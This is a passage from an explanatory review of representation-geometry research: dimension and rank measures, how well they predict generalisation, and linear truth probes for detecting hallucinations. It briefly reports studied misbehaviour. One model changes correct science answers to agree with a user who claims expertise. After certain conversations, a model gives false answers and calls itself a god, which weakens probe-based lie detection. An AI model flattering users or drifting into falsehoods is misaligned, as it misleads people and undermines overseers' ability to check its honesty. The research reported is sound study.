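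Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension of hidden states from the distances between neighbours. The TwoNN method, which Lee, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, takes each point's distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. If the points nearby are spread evenly over d dimensions, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. Dividing a ball's radius by m divides its volume by mᵈ, so

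P(r₂/r₁ > m) = 1/mᵈ

The median ratio is therefore 2^(1/d), which is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and 1.07 in ten.

Effective rank measures how many directions a matrix really uses. Every matrix has singular values, the factors by which it stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

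Singular values of 3 and 1 give shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective rank of 1.75. Singular values of 2 and 2 give an effective rank of 2. Some researchers use the squares of the singular values, which for centred hidden states are proportional to the variance along each direction. For 3 and 1, this gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an effective rank of 1.38. A related measure, the participation ratio, divides the square of the sum of the variances by the sum of their squares, which gives 100/82, or 1.22, for the same example. Values from studies that use different versions are therefore not comparable.

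Isotropy measures how evenly vectors spread over all directions. One common version adds up exp(c·w) over all the vectors w, where c is a vector of length one along a main direction of the set. It repeats this for each main direction and divides the smallest sum by the largest. For the vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the sums are 9.5 and 5.1, so the isotropy is 0.53. If all four vectors had length one, it would be 1.

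Manifold capacity measures how easily flat boundaries can separate groups of hidden states, such as those for pictures of dogs and those for pictures of cars. Suppose there are P groups. Projecting all the points onto a few random directions tends to mix the groups. N is the smallest number of random directions at which the groups stay separable at least half of the time, and the capacity is P/N. A formula links N to the shape of the groups:

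N = P·D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

D is the effective dimension of a group, and R is its radius relative to the distance of its centre. Both give more weight to the points that matter for drawing the boundary. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1, and is low when a network has compressed its groups in ways that do little to separate them. With ten groups, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, the capacity is 0.18 and N is about 56. Halving D while keeping R and Ψ fixed doubles the capacity.

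| Measure | What researchers usually apply it to | Needs labelled groups? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic dimension | All hidden states at one layer, for many texts | No |
| Effective rank | The unembedding matrix (weights), or all hidden states at one layer | No |
| Isotropy | The unembedding vectors (weights) | No |
| Manifold capacity | The hidden states of each class | Yes |

Intrinsic dimension and effective rank both pass the coordinate test for centred hidden states, but effective rank is less reliable for unembedding vectors. The toy model's three vectors, (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), form a matrix with an effective rank of 1.99. Subtracting (1, 1) from each vector reduces the effective rank to 1 without changing any probability. The effective rank of a real model's unembedding vectors therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights training produced.

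### Forecasting performance on unseen classes

The best evidence that geometry predicts performance comes from image classifiers. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained networks of five architectures on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, with four learning rates, four weight decay strengths, two optimisers and several random seeds. Every network classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, and between 88% and 95% of the test images.

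They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer to sort pictures from classes the network had never seen. Networks with similar accuracy on the familiar classes differed widely on the new ones, and accuracy on the familiar classes was a weak and inconsistent predictor of these differences. Effective dimension, utility and the participation ratio, all measured on the familiar classes' hidden states, were much better predictors. Low values went with poor performance on new classes across architectures, model sizes, optimisers and two sets of new classes.

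Chou and colleagues interpret low dimension as a sign of overspecialisation. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them needs few features for its training task, and these are of little use for a new one. But an untrained network has a high dimension and still generalises badly, so comparing dimensions makes sense only between networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

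Chou and colleagues ran a tougher test on models that other people had trained. The software library PyTorch offers two versions of the weights for many image networks, and in the 20 architectures tested, the newer version is more accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers predicted that the version with the higher effective dimension and utility would do better on nine other data sets. Where both measures were higher for the same version, the prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

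This gap overstates what the geometry adds. The measures favoured the older version for 13 of the 14 architectures in the detailed results. A rule that always picked the older version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%, so the measures' advantage over that rule comes from a single architecture. The new training recipes may have both lowered the dimension and harmed transfer, in which case dimension would help predict poor transfer without causing it. The forecasts also did badly on the largest vision transformer, where the newer version did better on most of the data sets.

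The measures also predict performance only in some settings. When the new pictures showed the same classes with added noise or altered brightness, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. When the researchers retrained the whole network on a new task, rather than training only a linear classifier, both versions eventually performed similarly, though the older one sometimes learned faster at first.

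### Three phases of pretraining

For language models, the case for geometry rests mostly on how hidden states change during training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, analysed saved copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models from many stages of training. They fed each copy 15,000 web texts, took the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each, and computed the effective rank from the variances. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases:

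1. In a short warm-up, while the learning rate was still rising, the hidden states collapsed onto a few directions.
2. In an expansion phase, which they call entropy-seeking, the effective rank grew by a factor of two to three.
3. In a compression phase, variance became concentrated in the leading directions again and the effective rank fell.

The phases also appeared in models of different sizes and in intermediate layers. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 may then have gone through another expansion and compression.

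To connect the phases to behaviour, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple lookup program. The program finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. The closer a model's probabilities are to the program's, the more the model seems to rely on memorised short phrases. This similarity rose until near the end of expansion, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that seems to require combining information over longer stretches of text, rose mostly during compression.

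On this evidence, rank grows as a model memorises and shrinks as it generalises. (Kulkarni and colleagues, discussed below, report this result backwards.) But the rank, the memorisation score and the question scores all change with training time, so they would be correlated even if the rank had no effect on either ability. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

They identified a possible cause of the phases in a small model with a linear layer followed by softmax. Expansion and compression appeared only if some classes were more frequent than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold for language models. Gradient descent separated the frequent classes first, then had to reuse existing directions for the rare ones, which concentrated the variance. If this also happens in large models, the phases result from word frequencies and limited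 width, and would occur whether or not they helped the model to generalise.

Training after pretraining changes the rank again. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning on example answers and training on human preferences both raised the effective rank. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it and made the model's attempts less varied. On competition mathematics, the model was then more likely than before this stage to solve a problem within 16 attempts, but less likely to solve it within 256.

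When Li and colleagues kept only the ten leading directions of the hidden states, accuracy on the science questions fell from 0.838 to 0.225 in a Pythia model and from 0.970 to 0.155 in OLMo 2. Removing the leading directions had little effect. The models therefore use directions with little variance, so a falling effective rank does not mean that they have stopped using those directions.

### 108 models under controlled settings

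Earlier studies of Pythia linked a low effective rank in the unembedding matrix to poor performance, and some blamed it for the decline of small models late in training. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the link holds when training settings vary in a controlled way. They trained 108 models similar to OLMo in six sizes, with 4 million to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings and hidden states of 64 to 768 dimensions. Each size had 18 variants, which differed in batch size (the number of texts per training step), weight decay, learning rate, how far the learning rate fell by the end, and the amount of training text, from 8 to 128 billion tokens.

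At first sight, effective rank predicts performance well. The table gives its rank correlation with the loss. A negative value means that models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss.

| Loss on | Correlation | Correlation after controlling for training settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text like the training data | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Program code, as out-of-distribution text | −0.67 | −0.13 |
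| Text like the training data, after quantisation | −0.69 | −0.21 |
| Mathematical web pages, after fine-tuning on such pages | −0.64 | −0.18 |
| Text like the original training data, after that fine-tuning | −0.63 | −0.18 |

Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. After controlling for the settings, only the correlation in that row was statistically significant. Adding effective rank to a forecast based on model size and the amount of training did not improve the forecast of loss on familiar text. A different correction, which removed only the effect of size and data predicted by a fitted scaling law, left the first correlation at −0.72, which suggests that much of the link comes from the other settings.

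Individual models with similar loss can differ widely in effective rank. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Loss on familiar text closely tracked loss on program code and predicted it better than any geometric measure did.

Batch size and weight decay had the clearest effects on effective rank. As batch size grew, effective rank rose steadily, but the loss fell and then rose. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate small batches, and their repeated updates push the unembedding vectors in similar directions. Stronger weight decay also raised effective rank, although the smallest models had the lowest loss with weak weight decay. Keeping the learning rate relatively high at the end of training gave a higher effective rank and a worse loss. More training text improved both rank and loss, but the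 runs with more text also used larger batches, so the experiment does not separate the two causes.

Effective rank was not reliably linked to performance after fine-tuning on Python code either. Some models with a high effective rank learned the new data worse than models with a lower rank. After fine-tuning, all models of a given size had a similar loss on the original kind of text. The variants with weak weight decay, whose unembedding matrices had collapsed the most, tended to do best.

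Quantisation is the exception. The 4-million-parameter models with weak weight decay did well before quantisation despite a very low effective rank, but much worse afterwards. If a few directions dominate the unembedding matrix, rounding may wipe out the small differences along the others. Here the geometry reveals a weakness that the ordinary loss does not, though the pattern was less consistent in the larger models.

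To study the late decline, Kulkarni and colleagues compared the 14-million-parameter Pythia with a model of the same configuration except for one detail of how attention and the feed-forward network are connected. Late in training, Pythia's loss rose and its effective rank fell sharply. The other model showed neither change. A second version, trained on less text with small batches, reached a much lower effective rank and still did not get worse. A low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause the decline, but an abrupt fall may still matter, because the second version's rank fell gradually.

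These results weaken the claim that effective rank explains performance. They fit the premise that effective rank is a by-product of the training settings, which also affect performance. They do not rule out a link in larger models. In the 75-million-parameter models, the correlation was still a statistically significant −0.48 after controlling for the settings. That value comes from only 18 models with four or five controls, so it could be due to chance, but the correlation also tended to strengthen with model size. The study did not measure intermediate layers or set the effective rank directly.

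### Low dimension or high dimension

Some researchers describe good representations as low-dimensional and others as high-dimensional. In image classifiers, a 2019 study by Alessio Ansuini and colleagues linked low intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer to high accuracy, whereas Chou and colleagues linked low effective dimension to failure. These findings are compatible. In the capacity formula, a smaller D makes the familiar classes easier to separate, which helps with the training task, but the same compression can discard distinctions that a new task needs.

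The sign of the correlation between dimension and accuracy can also change with the task. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) found that among 52 ImageNet classifiers, a higher participation ratio in the last hidden layer went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.67 after controlling for model size. Among eight text models fine-tuned to tell positive from negative reviews, the correlation was −0.96. One direction is enough to separate two classes, and the most accurate of these models had a participation ratio of 1.27, close to the minimum of 1.

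The experiments that Yadav also presents as proof of causation do not establish it. Adding noise to hidden states raised their dimension and lowered accuracy, but noise also destroys information, which could itself explain the drop. In one network, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points as the participation ratio rose from about 10 to 229, and in another, accuracy fell by 75.7 points. Reducing the dimension with PCA left accuracy unchanged, which shows that the classifier did not need the discarded directions. For language models that generate text, the reported correlation of 0.69 is between two geometric measures, one of which is part of the other's formula, and neither measures performance.

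For language models, much of the conflict comes from confusing intrinsic and linear dimension. Lee and colleagues measured both in Pythia models, using the last token of artificial 16-word sentences. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, whatever the model's width. The linear dimension, the number of PCA directions that cover 99% of the variance, was in the hundreds or thousands and grew in proportion to the width. A model's hidden states can therefore lie on a surface with few dimensions that curves through many more.

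The two numbers also respond to different properties of text. Lee and colleagues varied how freely words could combine, by fixing groups of up to four neighbouring words that always occurred together. Freer combination raised both dimensions. Shuffling the words of each sentence, which destroys its meaning, lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear one:

| | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension |
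| --- | --- | --- |
| Grows with model width? | Hardly | Yes, in proportion |
| Effect of shuffling the words | Falls | Rises |
| Correlation with the size of the compressed data file, in models of 410 million parameters or more | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.86 to 0.96 |

The size of the compressed file measures the variety of word sequences, regardless of meaning. Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension reflects the form of the text and intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. If so, a high intrinsic dimension on coherent text would be a good sign, since the model distinguishes more meanings. During training, the intrinsic dimension fell sharply at around step 1,000 and then spread out again. Scores on standard language tests began to rise at the same time.

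*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) casts some doubt on the part about meaning. It showed that estimates of intrinsic dimension depend on how many different words the sampled texts end with. In Qwen3 8B, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in natural text, which contains thousands of different nouns but only a few dozen prepositions. When the samples contained 25 different words of each kind and 400 texts per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

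Hidden states for the same final word cluster together, so a dimension estimate based on each point's k nearest neighbours depends on how many texts share a final word. Suppose 10,000 texts are split evenly among n final words. If k is smaller than 10,000/n, nearly all of a point's neighbours share its final word, and the estimate reflects how the contexts of one word vary. If k is much larger, the estimate reflects how words differ from one another. For k = 128, the change begins at about 78 words, and adding words lowers the estimate up to that number and raises it afterwards. Osman and colleagues predicted this turning point without fitting any parameters and confirmed it for values of k from 16 to 512.

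In Lee and colleagues' sentences, the last word was always one of 50 jobs, but after shuffling it could be any of several hundred words. TwoNN uses only two neighbours, so both data sets should be in the range where having more distinct last words lowers the estimated dimension. Part of the fall after shuffling may therefore have nothing to do with meaning. The timing is some evidence that meaning plays a role, since the effect of shuffling appeared only around the step at which the models' language abilities began to improve. Repeating the experiment with the same last words in both conditions would separate the two explanations.

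Schulte (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argues from theory and experiments that common methods do not track the true intrinsic dimension of representations. Strictly, a model can produce only finitely many hidden states for prompts up to a fixed length, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. An estimate of 20 describes how the distances between sampled points grow, so it depends on the sample and the neighbourhood size.

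Geometric measures also depend on the text and on the model whose hidden states are measured. Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Metrics and LLMs*, applied eight such measures to the hidden states of individual texts. Two of them mostly tracked text length. For texts written by people, 88% to 97% of the variation came from the choice of model. After a correction for length, none of the measures tracked general text quality, although two estimates of intrinsic dimension correlated at about 0.54 with variety of vocabulary. Still, adding the measures to ordinary text statistics raised accuracy in identifying which of six models wrote a text from 69% to 78%.

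Comparisons between layers of one model are more reliable, because the texts stay the same. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of every model tested, at a value far below the width of the hidden states. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found a similar rise and fall in 28 open models that answered multiple-choice questions. In most of them, the peak came close to the layer at which the correct answer could first be read from the hidden state with the unembedding vectors. This locates where in the network an answer forms, but does not show which of two models will answer more questions correctly.

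### Why image and language results differ

The positive result for images and the negative result for language come from different comparisons. Chou and colleagues measured hidden states class by class and compared networks that were about equally accurate on familiar images. Kulkarni and colleagues measured the unembedding matrix without reference to any task, in models whose loss varied widely. The effective rank of those models' last hidden states varied little. Its correlation with loss was 0.77, opposite in sign to the unembedding matrix's, but shrank to −0.12 after controlling for training settings.

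A language model also has no obvious counterpart to a class of images. One could group hidden states by the next token, but a single context allows many next tokens, and texts that continue with "the" have little else in common. Task-specific measures may not be essential, since the participation ratio also worked well for images and does not depend on where the class boundaries are. However, computing it still required class labels to form the groups.

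The kind of new data also differed. The image networks were tested on new classes with a newly trained classifier, which can use any information the hidden states still hold. The language models were tested on the same task, predicting the next token, with a different kind of text. When the task stayed the same and only the kind of input changed, performance on familiar data was the best predictor in both fields, since accuracy on familiar images also best predicted accuracy on corrupted ones.

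Training settings play the same role in both studies, but only one controlled for them. The differences in geometry among the CIFAR-10 networks came largely from the learning rate and weight decay, which can also affect transfer in ways unrelated to geometry. This confounding matters for explaining why one model generalises better, but hardly matters for choosing between finished models.

Chou and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to language. To settle this, a study would need models with well over 75 million parameters, trained with several random seeds and varied settings, and matched for loss on familiar text. Researchers would group hidden states by something a later task depends on, such as the answer to a factual question. They would then use dimension and separability to forecast performance on new tasks, and publish the forecast before testing the models. The forecast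 would have to beat one based on the training settings alone.

To test whether dimension explains performance as well as predicting it, researchers would then train more models with an added penalty that raises or lowers the dimension, keeping the data and all other settings the same. Sheppard and colleagues did something similar with small networks and division problems. The experiment would also need a control penalty of equal strength that leaves the dimension unchanged, because almost any extra term in the loss changes how a model learns.

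## Telling true answers from false ones by their position

A single number for a whole model does not show which of its answers are wrong. The position of an individual hidden state might, and factual errors are a good test because most factual answers are plainly right or wrong. Discussions of this idea often run together three claims:

- When a model reads statements, the hidden states of true ones lie apart from those of false ones.
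- When a model answers questions, the hidden states behind its wrong answers lie apart from those behind its right ones.
- The position of a hidden state causes the wrong answer.

Evidence that a model's hidden states separate true from false statements is only weak evidence that they show when the model's own answer is wrong, since the state from which it writes a falsehood may look like any other. Even if wrong answers do lie apart from right ones, that may be only because they tend to concern obscure subjects.

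### Fitting a truth direction

A truth direction is the weight vector of a probe. Researchers collect statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and keep the hidden state h at the last token of each, at one layer. With μ for the average of these states, they fit weights w so that

p(true | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(h − μ)))

is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow this recipe. They score probes by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups but has them the wrong way round.

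In 2022, without using any labels, Collin Burns and colleagues found directions that separate true answers from false ones by searching for one that gave consistent results on yes–no questions. The next year Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks on a model's representations of statements about several subjects, and these networks could also judge the truth of statements about a subject they had not seen. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that a linear probe could also judge truth and carried over to new topics and sentence structures. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed when the same statements were negated.

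Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They found one direction that tracks truth in every sentence and another that reverses when the sentence is negated. In a toy version, the general direction is the first axis, with strength g, and the reversing one is the second, with strength r. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" learns the weights (g, r):

| Statement | True? | Hidden state | Probe's score |
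| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | Yes | (g, r) | g² + r² |
| Paris is in Australia | No | (−g, −r) | −g² − r² |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | (g, −r) | g² − r² |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−g, r) | r² − g² |

The probe is always right about the first two sentences. It is right about the negated ones if g is larger than r, and wrong about all of them if r is larger.

Poulis and colleagues found that whether a truth probe works on negated statements in Llama 3.1 8B depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on simple statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation linked to truth, and the general direction about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, which Bürger's team had studied. By the middle layers the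 general direction dominated, and the probe worked on negations too. A probe that succeeds on the kind of sentence it was trained on therefore may not have found truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently under negation.

### New topics and kinds of truth

The same city probe failed on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on a two-city version did little better, with an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city statements. A probe trained on the five-city statements themselves reached 0.82, so the information was present along a different direction. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. The harder statements were also longer, so length may account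 for part of the failure.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on statements whose truth depended on definition, observation, logic, a work of fiction or ethical standards. Probes trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. They scored close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on all of them.

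Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, but they acknowledge that the joint probe could succeed without a general one. For example, if truth in mathematics lies along (1, 0) and truth in history along (0, 1), a probe with weights (1, 1) separates true from false answers in both subjects, although the subjects share no truth direction.

They also found a measure that predicts how well a probe transfers. It modifies the cosine between two probes' weights w_A and w_B by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test texts' hidden states:

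w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along the other. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but this formula gives 0.83 because they differ only along the axis where the states barely vary. Across pairs of data sets, the measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It also passes the coordinate test, because an invertible change to the hidden states causes changes in w and Σ that cancel.

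The result is not very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, and probes that score the same texts alike will make the same judgements. The formula also requires a probe already trained on the new subject, so it explains a failure to transfer but cannot predict one for a subject without labels.

### New phrasings

A probe may fail on a new phrasing because it learned the wrong direction, or because the model's representations of true and false statements are no longer separated. To tell these cases apart, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on altered statements in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They added typos, inserted negations, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

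For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC for separating true from false simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell steadily as the text became less like ordinary writing, as measured by the probability the model assigned to it. It also fell on three harder sets of questions, and even on questions that the model answered correctly in a standard test, so the gap between true and false statements itself shrinks. Automatic rewriting can garble a sentence or change its meaning, which probably explains some of the decline.

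### Conversations that reverse the direction

A conversation can change how factual a statement scores, even when the statement stays the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B using the hidden state at the answer "Yes" or "No" to each yes–no question. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few false answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. To remove this confusion, they refitted the direction with opposite-day examples in the training data, so that it correctly separated true answers from false ones in both settings.

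They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced. One was about whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Scores for general facts stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the topic of the conversation reversed. The model's own answers changed too:

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
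| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

The consciousness figures depend on labelling "no" as the true answer when the question is whether the model has experiences. The labels for the chakra questions are less open to dispute.

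In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect than conversations in which the model appeared to have made the claims itself. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations change with the role the model is playing. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so the problem may get worse as models grow.

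This failure is especially serious for a lie detector, because the detector would classify as true the falsehoods that a conversation had led the model to accept. Adding further general facts to the test would not reveal the problem, since scores on such facts hardly changed.

### A model's own wrong answers

All the models above except the flattering one read text that someone else had supplied. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) instead had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven data sets. They used another language model to mark the answers, then trained a probe on the hidden states at the end of each answer. Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge sets but mostly failed to transfer between these and the biology or mathematics sets. Training on six sets did not produce a good probe for the seventh.

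Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues describe as nearly orthogonal. This is an overstatement, since random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. It does not affect the evidence for the failures of transfer. Adding the weights of the seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data, as expected if each subject had its own direction.

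Even within general knowledge, errors can arise in different ways. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, who has strong ties to Chicago. A model that writes that Obama studied in Chicago may be drawing on the same association as one that writes, falsely, that he was born there. A model that invents a birthplace for an unknown person has no such association to draw on.

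They tested this with 12,293 factual questions. For each wrong answer, they stopped later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the prediction changed. If it changed more than it did for correct answers on average, they counted the error as driven by an association. For Llama 3 8B this gave three groups:

| Answer | Number | AUROC of detectors that compare it with correct answers |
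| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 3,506 | |
| Wrong, driven by an association | 1,406 | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| Wrong, with no strong association | 7,381 | 0.86 to 0.93 |

When the model made errors driven by association, its hidden states largely overlapped with those for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or false. The overlap resembles the false neighbours that a geometric memory can produce.

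The errors had been sorted by an intervention on attention, so association-driven errors were bound to resemble correct answers to some extent. The finding is more convincing because changing the hidden states of the subject and of the last token gave the same grouping. Subject popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, accounts for some of the detectors' success. Among the least-viewed subjects, 94% of answers were errors without a strong association, so a detector that only recognised obscure names would catch many of them. Among the most-viewed subjects, association-driven errors made up 14% of answers and about 30% of errors.

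The overlap also limited refusal training. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse questions it would get wrong and still answer those it would get right. It learned to refuse 82% of the questions behind errors without an association, but only 33% of those behind association-driven errors. *HACK* (2025) describes another group of errors, in which models answer wrongly although they hold the right answer, for example after a story about students who only need to pass a test.

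### Measuring the text of the answer

Some geometric studies of hallucination, meaning fluent but false output, analyse the finished answer instead of the model's hidden states. They pass the answer to a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns a text into one vector. The vector's position can help to detect errors, but it comes from the encoder, so it cannot explain why the model made the mistake.

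Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, asked ten open models with up to 32 billion parameters about 100 recurring events, for both 2020 and 2022. Each model answered every question 150 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 87.9% of a sample of 1,000. After filtering, 231,473 answers remained, each represented as a vector of 384 numbers.

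In most cases, correct answers to a question lay closer together than false ones, as one would expect, since there are fewer ways to name the right winner of an event than a wrong one. The two groups still overlapped heavily, and the average distance between a correct and a false answer was only 1.13 times the average distance within a group. Ricco and colleagues then calculated the single direction that best separates the groups relative to their spread. Along that direction, the ratio rose to 7.26.

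With only 150 points in 384 dimensions, a high ratio is easy to get, so accuracy on held-out answers is better evidence. That accuracy averaged 87.2%, and 30 to 50 labelled answers were enough to nearly reach it. But the researchers fitted a new direction for each question and model and did not test whether these directions transferred. Such a direction may encode "names the right winner" for one event, in which case it would not help identify true answers about another.

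Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, did use hidden states, and found that separation depends on the task. They classified each state by its distance from the average state of right and of wrong answers, at whichever layer worked best. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Model | Short factual questions (HaluEval) | Multi-step questions (MuSiQue) | Summaries (HaluEval) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
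| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.94 |

Cherukuri and Varshney explain the pattern by the number of acceptable answers. Where only one answer is right, hidden states that no longer reflect the question collapse into a small region, which they call a basin. Misconceptions don't cause this collapse, because the model recalls them as confidently as facts. The small models fit this account, but the two larger ones show the reverse. Cherukuri and Varshney's theorem gives a lower bound on the ratio of the spread of correct states to that of false ones, and this bound rises with the number of acceptable answers. In Llama 3.2 1B the measured ratio fell instead, from 4.55 on short questions to 1.45 on summaries.

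In these data the false states were more tightly packed than the true ones, the opposite of what Ricco and colleagues found. Both results can be right, since one comes from comparing many answers to a single question and the other from comparing answers to thousands of different questions.

The perfect scores on MuSiQue probably come from some surface difference between the right and wrong answers, because they appeared at layers 1 and 3, where a model has hardly begun to process a text. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that this is a general problem with benchmarks whose false answers were written by a model on instruction. In HaluEval, sentence encoders placed the right answer closer to the question than the wrong one in 88% to 97% of pairs. Marín then built 212 pairs in which a person without expert knowledge had written the wrong answer from memory,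 at about the same length as the right one. On these pairs the rate fell to between 69% and 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of Marín's evidence counts against the explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote plausible false answers to the same 212 questions, the rate was 73% to 76%, about as low as for the human answers. So telling a model to write something false doesn't by itself make the answer easy to spot. Something else about HaluEval, perhaps a mismatch in length or style between its paired answers, seems to inflate the scores. The human answers also came from only one person.

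Marín also claims that angle cannot separate true answers from false ones on the same topic. Sentence encoders learn to place texts with similar words and subjects close together, so "Sydney" and "Canberra" should lie in much the same direction from a question about Australia's capital. On TruthfulQA's 817 questions, the angle between question and answer gave an AUROC of 0.365, so the false answer was usually closer to the question. A score based on the typical direction from question to true answer reached 0.535, no better than chance. A trained classifier reached 0.731, which Marín attributes to true answers being longer and more cautious. Testing answers matched for length and tone would show whether that is the whole reason. Marín presents the claim as an unproven working hypothesis about encoders, not about the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer.

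### Moving a state to change the answer

At the last layer, the position of the hidden state causes the error, because the model's output is computed from it. If we treat a year as one token, a model writes "1887" because its hidden state lies in the region where the unembedding vector for "1887" scores highest. The state should lie in the same region when 1887 is the correct answer, so being there doesn't show that an answer is false. The more interesting claim is that some direction in earlier layers makes answers true or false.

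Ying and colleagues tested this on 1,024 factual questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding specialised truth directions raised the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, which is about a 5% increase in the odds. Adding the general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07. The effect was largest when the model already favoured the right answer and minimal when it favoured the wrong one, so steering reinforced correct answers but did not correct errors.

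Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma before it answered, along a direction that normally made it say "yes". Steering along the same direction made it say "no" after the chakra conversation, but still made it say "yes" after the consciousness conversation. They caution that this direction, read before the answer, is not the factuality direction that reversed.

Cherukuri and Varshney moved the states of correct answers towards the average of the false ones and reported a higher probability of hallucination. According to their description of the method, that probability came from a classifier trained on the same two groups of states. Moving a state towards the false group will raise such a classifier's estimate regardless of what the model then writes.

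### A confident false date

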